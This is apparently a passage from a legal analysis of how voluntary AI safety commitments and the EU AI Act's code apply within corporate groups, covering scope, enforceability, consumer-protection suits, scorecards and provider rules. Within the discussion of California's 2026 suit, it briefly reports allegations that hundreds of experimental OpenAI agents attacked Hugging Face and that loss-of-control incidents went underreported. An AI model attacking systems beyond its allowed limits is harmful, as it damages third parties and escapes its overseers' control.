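Unlike the other texts, the glossary also covers the different versions of a single model, which can vary in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a signatory assesses systemic risk, it has to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the widely used ones. A company therefore has to consider a copy without safeguards that its own researchers use, as well as the version it sells. Its safety framework must also take account of models that it is still developing or uses internally.

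Weaker models can face fewer requirements. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for that risk to arise, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from trivial differences), and it must have no known feature that would make it materially more dangerous. The signatory can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies as a whole, the signatory also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. The signature still covers the model, unlike one that falls below a White House threshold.

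Which company developed the reference model also matters for this exemption. The signatory must know the reference model well, and the Code assumes that it does for any model "developed by the Signatory itself". For anyone else's model, it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. In the worked example, the division could use the lab's 95 as a reference for its own 90 fairly easily if both belonged to one signatory. If the lab were a separate sister company outside the signature, the division would first need all of that information.

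### Who decides whether a model is in scope

Under the White House and Seoul commitments, each company judges for itself which of its models are covered. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025).

The White House commitments require reports for significant new public releases within scope. On the fixed reading of the July wording, OpenAI probably had to publish one for GPT-4.1, which was very likely more powerful than the original GPT-4. On the moving reading it probably didn't, because OpenAI said only that the model beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. The spokesperson may have been describing OpenAI's own policy rather than the commitments. Still, the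 remark shows that whether a company reports on a model can depend heavily on how the company uses the word "frontier".

In a more recent American scheme, the government decides which models are covered, rather than the companies. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency designates each "covered frontier model" based on a classified test of its cyber capabilities, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The law firm contrasts this secrecy with the EU's published criteria.

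Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that leading AI companies agreed in August to a voluntary framework under that order. They can give the government a model to review for up to 30 days before release. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. It reportedly covers closed-source, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside it. If a company released a closed model and an equally capable open-weight one, only the closed model might be covered. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't use its wording to argue about whether a model is covered, as they can with GPT-4.1.

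### Promises about models and promises about the organisation

The White House scope clauses apply only "where commitments mention particular models". Five of the eight commitments contain promises limited to models or systems in scope: red-teaming, protecting weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, and publishing reports. The other three, on information sharing, societal harms and socially useful AI, aren't about particular models, so they apply to a signatory even if none of its models is in scope.

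Some commitments combine promises about models beyond the frontier with promises that apply whether or not a company has such a model. The red-teaming commitment also requires companies to support research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and the commitment on marking content also requires them to work with the rest of the industry on technical standards.

Companies agreed to red-team "major public releases" and to report on significant ones. These promises may not cover a powerful model that a company only uses internally, although the company must still protect the model's weights if the model is in scope.

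The Seoul commitments and the EU Code also mix promises about individual models with broader ones. In Seoul, companies promised to assess the risks of each frontier model. They also promised to assign staff and resources to safety and to explain how outsiders are involved. Under the EU Code, a signatory writes a safety report on each model with systemic risk but keeps one framework for all of them.

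Promises about the organisation apply however capable its models are, so reading "the company" broadly can only extend them. In the worked example, the group has no model in scope under the July wording but still has to share information about risks. The division and the start-up have to contribute if and only if they are part of "the company".

A corporate group can keep some of these promises centrally. For example, one team can join an industry forum on behalf of the whole group, but each model has to be red-teamed separately. Sharing information is harder to centralise than forum membership, because the people who discover a dangerous capability may work in a subsidiary. If the promise covers only the parent and the subsidiary tells nobody, the parent could take part in the forum without knowing about the capability.

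## In what sense a signatory is bound

A promise can bind a company in three senses. A court might enforce the promise itself, by ordering the company to keep it or to pay for breaking it. A regulator might consider the promise when applying another law, such as a ban on misleading consumers. Or the public might hold the company to its word through bad press, lost customers and published scorecards.

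The White House and Seoul commitments almost certainly don't bind anyone in the first sense. They could matter in the second, although nobody seems to have used them that way yet. Most of the pressure to keep them has come from the public. The EU Code is stronger because the AI Office enforces the law behind it.

### Contract law

An American contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in exchange for what it gets. Both sides must also appear to be making a deal, and they can prevent courts from enforcing even a serious promise by making clear that they don't want it to have legal effect. English law similarly requires the parties to intend to create legal relations.

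The White House commitments don't look like a deal of this kind. The companies made them voluntarily, and the administration called them a first step towards binding obligations, which suggests it didn't think they were binding yet. The administration doesn't seem to have promised anything in return, not even a delay in regulation. A contract with the federal government also needs an official with authority to make one, and the announcements name no such official.

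The wording is another obstacle, because a court has to know what would count as breaking a promise. Some of the passages that Wang and colleagues reprint in their appendix are fairly firm, such as the promise to "establish or join a forum" for shared safety standards. In others, the companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information, or they "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and a judge would struggle to decide how much power such a team needs.

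The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks is more definite. But each company decides which risks are intolerable, and it may change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. Because each company can rewrite the promise on its own, the promise is a poor basis for a contract. The text also doesn't specify a governing law or a court, which would be a strange omission if companies from Toronto to Abu Dhabi thought they were taking on legal duties.

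If either text were a contract, the government that received the promise would be the obvious plaintiff. The Trump administration has its own accord with several of the same companies and little reason to sue over Biden's. Members of the public would find it harder to sue, because American courts usually treat them as incidental beneficiaries of a government contract, who cannot enforce it unless the parties meant to give them that right.

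American courts can sometimes enforce a promise made without anything in return if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out. A hospital could bring such a claim if it chose a model because the developer had promised outside red-teaming, then suffered harm from a flaw that red-teaming would have caught, but the case would be hard to win. The hospital would have to show that it relied on the public pledge and not just on its purchase contract, which probably has its own safety terms and may exclude promises made elsewhere.

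Companies can also be sued for keeping a pledge. AI users in two states have brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over their public agreement to "pace the frontier" by slowing development together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes alleged harm to paid subscribers. An agreement can break antitrust law without being a valid contract, so companies could be liable for making a safety pledge even if they couldn't enforce it against one another. The White House and Seoul commitments carry less of this risk because they mostly concern each company's own conduct. Under the Seoul text, for example, a company can halt a dangerous model whether or not its rivals halt theirs.

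### How a broken promise can be deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can enforce this ban without a contract. The FTC would argue that a company misled people about what it was doing, and would use the company's promise as evidence.

Suppose a developer's website tells customers that outside experts red-team every major model before release, as the company promised the White House. The developer then releases a model that no outsider has tested. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency would have to show three things:

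1. The company made a claim to consumers, or left out something they needed to know. The sentence on the website is a claim. The White House's own fact sheet probably isn't one, because the government wrote it, but OpenAI reprinted the commitments on its site and so made them partly its own statement.
2. The claim was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably. The FTC would establish what the sentence meant to an ordinary customer and then prove that the company hadn't done it.
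3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect a decision such as which product to buy. The FTC usually presumes this when a company makes a claim in express words.

The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that any customer lost money.

A company can break a promise without deceiving anyone. If it sincerely made a commitment in 2023 and changed its mind in 2025, the statement was true at the time. The FTC would have a better deception case if the company never intended to comply, or if it left the promise on its website after it stopped complying. A company that openly abandons a commitment may therefore run less legal risk than one that quietly ignores it.

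At the second step, a company could use the scope clauses to argue that the untested model wasn't powerful enough to count. That defence would be weaker if its advertising left out the limit, because the FTC considers how reasonable customers understood the claim, not what the drafters meant. Materiality might also be hard to prove, because most chatbot users have probably never heard of the White House commitments, though a bank or hospital choosing a supplier might have.

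The closest precedents are about privacy. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking cookies, in breach of an earlier order. One charge was that Google had misrepresented how far it followed a voluntary code of the online advertising industry. The case shows that the FTC can base a charge on a voluntary code, at least when a company has publicly said it follows the code. A first offence under Section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, and the large fines come when a company breaks that order, as in Google's case.

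No public FTC case seems to have used an AI safety commitment this way. The current administration may not want to start, since its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden to ensure they didn't "unduly burden AI innovation". Private citizens can't bring such a case themselves, because only the FTC can sue under Section 5.

### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

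At least ten states used their own consumer protection laws against OpenAI in 2026, and four non-profits brought a related case against five AI businesses. The suits are about what the companies told the public about safety, but none appears to depend on the White House or Seoul commitments.

| Who sued | When | Entities sued | Main public statements at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI Global, OpenAI OpCo, and Sam Altman personally | Advertising and assurances that ChatGPT is safe and reliable |
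| Eight states, separately | October 2026 | "OpenAI" in press reports | Claims that ChatGPT is safe |
| Four non-profits | November 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, Anthropic PBC, Google LLC, Meta Platforms, Inc. and two SpaceX companies | Executives' own warnings about the technology |
| California | November 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed defendants | Assurances about monitoring and secure testing |

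California's case comes closest to the subject of the commitments. It follows an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It calls those statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but it doesn't cite any voluntary commitment. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified.

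A state lawyer would probably choose OpenAI's own assurances over the 2023 White House pledge, because they are more recent and more specific, and there is no dispute about which models they cover. The pledge could still be supporting evidence that OpenAI knew what precautions it ought to take.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) similarly leaves the government pledges out of the part on how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, and quotes the company's safety page, LinkedIn posts and advertisements. Four of the ten counts are for deceptive and unfair practices and two are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. A voluntary commitment might also support a negligence claim, because courts often let a plaintiff use an industry's own standards as evidence of reasonable care, although whether a company followed them does not settle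 whether it was careful.

When a public statement comes simply from "OpenAI", a plaintiff has to decide which OpenAI companies to sue. Florida sued every company that might be responsible and described a role for each. It alleges that the Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is the non-profit parent and sets safety policy, and that OpenAI Group PBC is the main for-profit company beneath it. It also alleges that OpenAI Holdings owns the core intellectual property, that OpenAI OpCo develops the products and runs ChatGPT subscriptions, and that OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent. California sued the two companies at the top and included unnamed defendants as placeholders that it can fill in later.

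California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total therefore depends on how many companies are defendants, but much more on how the court counts violations. A defendant could owe $2.5 billion if each of a million misled customers counted as one violation, but $25,000 if the court instead counted ten misleading statements.

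In October, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts, accusing it of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). News reports name the defendant only as "OpenAI", so they don't show which legal entities the states sued, and they don't mention the voluntary commitments. Iowa's attorney general complained that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Such cases can be expensive to lose or settle. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

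The non-profits' case shows that private groups can sometimes use state law where they couldn't use the FTC Act. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other groups, relies on the same California law as the attorney general's suit. Private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. Among the Google companies, the groups sued Google LLC but not Alphabet or DeepMind Technologies Limited, although the complaint quotes a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of advanced AI. They evidently thought Google LLC was the right company to answer for the lab's work, but no court has yet agreed.

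These plaintiffs can sue whichever companies made the product or the misleading statements, without working out which OpenAI company accepted the White House commitments in 2023. Someone suing over the pledge itself would have to identify the company that made it and then connect that company to today's defendants, because OpenAI completed its restructuring after the pledge, in October 2025.

### Regulators' other powers

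A regulator can put pressure on a company without going to court. Fifteen states demanded explanations from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California also served a subpoena on 30 September, nearly seven weeks before it sued. According to Xinhua, the state claims that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, investigators with legal powers learned of considerably more incidents than OpenAI had reported voluntarily.

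California has also turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false statements about whether they comply. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The act counts affiliates' revenue toward the size threshold, which addresses at least one of the questions about corporate groups that the Seoul text leaves open. These duties apply whether or not a company signed in Seoul, so a signature adds little in California for developers of this size. It still matters for smaller signatories and for companies that the act doesn't reach.

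### Statements to investors

Investors can also sue a company over statements it makes when selling shares to the public. Under US securities law, buyers can recover losses if a registration statement contained a materially false claim, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. If a prospectus falsely stated that the company complied with the Seoul commitments, investors could sue over that statement, even though the commitments have no legal force on their own. Vague statements are much safer for the company, because courts often dismiss phrases like "we are committed to safety" as talk that no reasonable investor relies on.

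The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's planned listing, describes Anthropic's legal form as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". This general phrase doesn't mention the White House or Seoul commitments. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law allows only stockholders with a large enough holding to sue over that duty, so members of the public can't use it to enforce a safety pledge.

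Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives an example of how a pledge can be narrowed in a document written for investors. On his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators under "Pacing the Frontier" but treats the rest of the plan as something the whole industry would have to do together. A careful company has good reason to add such conditions, since shareholders could sue over an unconditional promise.

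On the prospectus cover, "we" means Anthropic, PBC alone, because the sentences concern its incorporation in Delaware and its sale of shares. Elsewhere in such documents, companies usually define "we" to include their subsidiaries, as Alphabet does with its own name in its annual report. Under that wider definition, a parent's claim to investors that "we" test all frontier models before release is false if a subsidiary doesn't test its own, whether or not the subsidiary joined a pledge. Investors could complain, but the claim wouldn't be a promise by the subsidiary to the government.

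Other people can also quote a company's statements to investors in their lawsuits. The non-profits quote an amended version of Anthropic's filing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Public scorecards

The third sense of "bound" depends on outsiders finding out what a company has done. For the White House commitments, the most thorough attempt to do this is a study by Wang and colleagues, published in August 2025. They scored each of the 16 companies on 30 items, without using leaks or press reports. For each item, they searched the company's main documents, used an AI search tool to find more, and recorded a justification for the score.

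Two of the researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. If both had awarded points at random about half the time, they would have agreed on about half the items, so their agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. The researchers attributed the disagreements mainly to the commitments' ambiguous wording, and also to uneven documentation. Small differences between companies' scores therefore don't mean much.

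The large differences are more convincing. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple met four (13%), and the other nine companies scored between 37% and 53%. The overall average was 53%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, but the first group included most of the leading labs, which may simply have had more to publish.

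Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them had no audio or image models and got the points automatically. On protecting model weights, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another. The averages differ because Palantir gets no points in the text but full marks in the detailed scores. Protecting model weights was the weakest area on either figure, though a company may have good security reasons for not describing its defences. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

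For indicators about a particular model, the researchers judged each company on its flagship, the model they considered its most prominent or capable. They based this rule on the two scope clauses, but acknowledge that other models may be in scope. The rule makes the work manageable, but the scores reveal little about a company's other divisions. If a company thoroughly tested its flagship while another division released a powerful model with no testing, the company's red-teaming score would stay the same.

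The indicators about the organisation have a different weakness, because good work in one part of a business can earn credit for all of it. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. They also searched by company name, so they could have missed work that a subsidiary published under its own name.

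A high score doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything, since a company may have planned the same work before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have done, partly to make this easier to judge. A few signatories already publish something similar. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to the steps it has taken. The researchers cite the page as a good example, but they don't treat a company's own account as conclusive evidence of whether it complied. They disagreed with Meta, for example, when it counted publishing material about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies.

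Journalists have had some success asking companies about their commitments. On the first anniversary of the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done to meet them, and all but Inflection answered. The companies did not have to reply, so asking works best with those that care about their reputation for safety.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. It is much harder to judge from outside whether the company follows it. A scorer also has to decide whose framework counts. Google DeepMind publishes the Frontier Safety Framework for the group's models, so a scorer who credits Google with it is treating the signatory and its lab as one organisation.

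## How the EU Code ties a signature to the provider of a model

A signature to the EU Code is easier to match to a specific company within a corporate group than a signature to the White House or Seoul commitments, because the AI Act identifies who must comply. Companies sign the Code to show that they meet duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which apply only to providers of general-purpose models. A lawyer can therefore check which company provides a particular Gemini model and whether that company signed, instead of guessing what "Google" meant on a list.

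The Act defines a provider by what it does with a model, not by its place in a corporate group. One group can contain several providers, and a company can be the provider of one model but not of another.

### Who counts as the provider

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person, company, public authority, agency "or other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not customers pay. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity.

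The grammar leaves some doubt when one company trains a model and another sells it. The first "develops" the model and the second "has" it "developed", so both might seem to qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which came out eight days after the Code, help with four examples:

- Company A develops a model and places it on the market. A is the provider.
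- Company B develops a model on A's behalf, and A places it on the market. A is the provider.
- Company A develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that C hosts. A is the provider.
- Several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which places it on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be.

These guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission relies on the guidelines when it enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a provider that reads the Act differently should expect the Commission to dispute its reading.

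### A lab and its parent

Suppose a lab subsidiary trains a model and its parent sells it in Europe under the parent's trademark. This case best fits the second example, because the parent had the model developed and placed it on the market. The parent is therefore the provider and needs to sign if the group wants to rely on the Code. The lab has no provider duties for that model.

Google may be an example, since DeepMind Technologies Limited does research and development for other companies in its group. If so, Gemini's provider is probably another group company, though DeepMind's accounts don't show which one.

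The answer can change if the lab owns the model and supplies it to the parent as a finished product. According to the European Commission, a developer that first supplies its model to another company on the EU market is the provider, even if the other company builds the model into a chatbot. If the supply happens outside the EU, the developer still becomes the provider once the chatbot reaches the EU market. But if the developer has clearly ruled out any use of the model there, the company selling the chatbot is the provider of the model too.

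The rule for supplies outside the EU would apply to a London lab supplying its Californian parent. The group could then, in principle, choose which of its companies is the provider by adding a sentence to an internal contract.

| Arrangement within the group | Likely provider of the model |
|---|---|
| Lab trains a model for its parent, which sells it under the parent's trademark | Parent |
| Lab trains a model and sells it under the lab's own name | Lab |
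| Lab publishes its own model on a platform that a sister company runs | Lab |
| Several group companies build a model together | Usually the one that coordinates the work |
| Lab supplies its model outside the EU to a sister company, which puts it in a product for Europe | Lab, or the sister if the lab has clearly excluded the EU |

The Commission probably wasn't thinking of corporate groups when it wrote these rules. It refers throughout to "actors" and doesn't discuss parents or subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether handing a model to a sister company counts as a commercial supply. Trademarks add another difficulty, because many groups keep theirs in a separate company that neither trains nor sells anything. The most sensible approach is to identify the provider as the company that offers the model to customers as its own, even if another company holds the trademark.

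Even if nobody sells a model, the Commission counts it as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A subsidiary that trained a general-purpose model only to run its own delivery service could therefore be a provider.

Providers outside the EU generally have to appoint an authorised representative inside it, with a written mandate to carry out their obligations. A corporate group could appoint its Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary would then deal with the AI Office on the provider's behalf without becoming the provider, so its name on the correspondence would be weak evidence of who has the provider's duties.

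A corporate group can also sign through the wrong company. If the parent signed but the lab turned out to be the provider, the lab would have to show that the signature was meant to cover it too. Submitting its own form would be easier, because the European Commission sets no deadline for signing.

### The 2026 wording on undertakings

The Commission promised to review its guidelines as experience accumulated, but it doesn't seem to have revised them since July 2025. In July 2026, lawmakers added wording about groups to the Act itself through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

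The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page gives the AI Office sole charge of supervising most AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same provider develops both the system and the underlying general-purpose model. The same applies when "providers forming part of the same undertaking" develop them. For example, if a lab provides a model and its sister company provides a chatbot built on it, the AI Office supervises both. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

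"Undertaking" is the EU competition law term for a single economic unit, which can include a parent company and the companies it controls. In negotiations, the European Parliament wanted "group of undertakings", while the Council, which represents the member states, preferred "same undertaking", according to Mondaq. The final text uses the Council's wording. The amending regulation's preamble, on EUR-Lex, lists coherence, clarity and effectiveness as the reasons for the wider supervision.

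The change doesn't make one company responsible for another's model. But the phrase "providers forming part of the same undertaking" only makes sense if an undertaking can contain more than one provider. This is good evidence that a group isn't a single provider under the Act, and that one provider's signature doesn't cover the others. It also weakens the argument that a whole group could qualify as an "other body" under the definition.

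### When a sister company fine-tunes the model

A sister company can become a provider without training a model from scratch, if it changes the lab's model enough. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission offers an indicative test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under this test, a company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

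Suppose the lab trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the one-third threshold at 10²⁵. A sister company that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider if it uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations (40% of the original compute), but not if it uses 6 × 10²⁴ (20%).

If a company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission provides a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) otherwise. The lab's model is presumed to pose systemic risk because it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the higher threshold applies.

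| Sister's modification | Share of the original compute | Original compute known | Original compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 7% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 20% | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Provider | Provider |

The sister company is therefore better off knowing how much compute the lab used to train the model. If the lab kept that figure secret even from its own group, the sister company could become a provider after a fairly modest amount of fine-tuning. In practice, the sister company would struggle to convince the AI Office that it had no way of asking the lab for the figure.

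The Commission's total includes the final training run and the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even if the developer later discards that data. It doesn't include safety testing or failed experiments. If the sister used 8 × 10²⁴ operations for training and 3 × 10²⁴ for private synthetic data, its total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

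Companies may estimate compute to within 30%, so the threshold is approximate. If the lab reports 3 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵, which puts the one-third threshold between 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The smaller modification in the example is below this range, but the larger one is inside it, so the sister company might contest the result if it obtained a better estimate of the original model's compute.

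If the sister company becomes a provider, its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification, but its duties on systemic risk are wider. The Commission presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk because the original did, so the sister company itself has to notify the Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the risks, even though the lab has signed the Code.

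The compute test applies only to a company that is distinct from the original provider and isn't acting on its behalf. When the provider develops its model further, or has someone else do so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. If the lab is the provider and commissions the sister company to fine-tune the model, the lab remains the provider and its signature covers the result, whether the work takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations or 1.2 × 10²⁵.

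When a lab's sister company modifies the lab's model, it can be hard to tell on whose behalf the sister company is working. Both may take instructions from the same parent, and the sister company may want the modified model for its own product as well as for the lab. The Commission decides case by case and suggests looking at who controls the model's weights. If the sister company fine-tunes the model through an interface while the lab keeps the weights, the lab looks more like the one making the modification. If the sister company copies the weights to its own servers and releases the result under its own name, it looks like a separate provider.

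### Related companies in the safety chapter

The Code's safety and security chapter places its duties on "Signatories", and none of its ten commitments extends them to a signatory's parent, subsidiaries or sister companies. The European Commission's glossary says outside evaluators must be independent of a signatory's "subsidiaries or associates", but this rule doesn't require those companies to do anything.

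Even as a rule about evaluators, the wording is incomplete because it omits parents and sister companies. The glossary doesn't define "associates". In accounting, an associate is usually a company over which another has significant influence but not control, which doesn't describe a sister company. On a literal reading, an evaluator owned by the lab's parent might therefore count as independent if only the lab had signed. The AI Office would probably object, since signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The problem mostly disappears if the parent is the signatory, because the evaluator would then be its subsidiary.

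Commitment 8 does not seem to extend a signature to a whole corporate group, although signatories promise to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The chapter lists these levels as the board in its supervisory role, the executives, the operational teams and, where they exist, internal and external auditors. Most of these are layers within one company. External auditors are separate, but a client's signature does not bind them to the Code, so a separate company is not bound just because it counts as a "level".

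The definition of "management body" also suits a single company. A management body is a corporate organ, appointed under national law, that sets the organisation's strategy and oversees its managers. Each company in a group has its own board, but the group itself has none, although the parent's board may make the important decisions. The Code lets signatories give oversight to another suitable independent body and adapt the arrangements to their structure, so a lab could probably use a risk committee on its parent's board.

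This could become awkward at DeepMind, for example, because other Alphabet companies directly employ the lab's workforce. If DeepMind Technologies Limited were the signatory, it would have to assign responsibilities to people who formally work for those companies. It would need the companies to cooperate, but cooperating wouldn't make them signatories.

Several other commitments depend on related companies in the same way. A signatory promises to secure its models and the physical infrastructure they run on, which may be in a sister company's data centre. If the data centre is badly protected, only the signatory has broken its commitment. The signatory also promises to make it easier for companies that build on its models, which may include a sister company with a chatbot, to report serious incidents. A signature can therefore change how a sister company works, through contracts or instructions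 from the parent, without giving it any duties under the Code.

### Signing part of the Code, or none of it

xAI is the only company on the European Commission's list with a partial signature, which covers just the safety and security chapter. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code only for the duties that chapter covers. For systemic risk, the AI Office can focus on whether xAI does what the chapter requires, but for documentation and copyright, xAI is in the same position as a company that never signed. The partial signature doesn't let xAI pass its documentation and copyright duties to a sister company.

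A company that has no systemic-risk model and no plans to build one may still sign the safety chapter. The European Commission then expects it to specify which of its models will follow the chapter's measures. The signature covers only those models, but the public list doesn't name them.

If the sister company in the fine-tuning example becomes a provider and never signs, the Act still binds it just as it binds the lab. Like Meta, it has to explain its own measures to the AI Office. It can't rely on the lab's signature, because the lab signed as the provider of a different model.

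Belonging to the same group should still make compliance easier. The sister company could adopt the lab's safety framework, run the same tests and use the same security rules. If it then compared its measures with the Code's, it would find few differences. But it would have to apply the framework to its own modified model, whose risks may be different. It could also sign the Code in its own right, which would probably be simpler if it was already doing most of what the Code requires.

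A signature doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. The Code's drafters wrote that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of meeting the Act's requirements. The preamble on EUR-Lex describes the legal effect of such codes as limited, because they don't create a presumption that a provider conforms with the Act. Future European technical standards would create that presumption. The lab and its sister company, which didn't sign, therefore have the same kind of duties and differ mainly in how much each has to explain.

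A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission's guidance on signing mentions neither a notice period nor a penalty. A company that withdraws goes back to showing compliance by other means. Its duties under the Act continue, and the Commission can still fine it for breaches of the Act it committed while it was a signatory.

### Fines and group turnover

The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include fines, began on 2 August 2026. During the year before, the Commission was prepared to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they hadn't yet implemented everything in the Code. It now expects full compliance, except for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027.

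The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, mishandles a request for information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Breaking the Code is not itself a ground for a fine, so a signatory that ignores a commitment risks one only if it has also broken the Act, though the broken commitment could help the Commission prove its case. The Commission must also consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount, and under its guidelines, keeping them may lower the fine.

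Article 101 doesn't make clear whether the 3% cap on fines applies to the provider's own turnover or to the whole group's. Suppose the provider is a lab subsidiary with a turnover of €1 billion, mostly from research services for its parent, in a group with a turnover of €300 billion. The maximum fine would be €30 million based on the lab's turnover, or €9 billion based on the group's.

The wording favours the lower figure, because it refers to providers and "their" turnover and doesn't mention undertakings or groups. The Act bases fines for other offences, such as using a banned type of AI, on an undertaking's turnover, so lawmakers could have used the word here.

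There is also a reasonable case for the higher figure. In competition law, the Commission can base the maximum fine on the whole undertaking, and the Court of Justice has done the same for data protection fines. Article 101 also requires fines to be "dissuasive", and €30 million wouldn't deter a group of that size. But the data protection rules are an imperfect precedent because they expressly refer to the competition-law meaning of an undertaking. The lower figure seems more likely under the current text, though a court could disagree.

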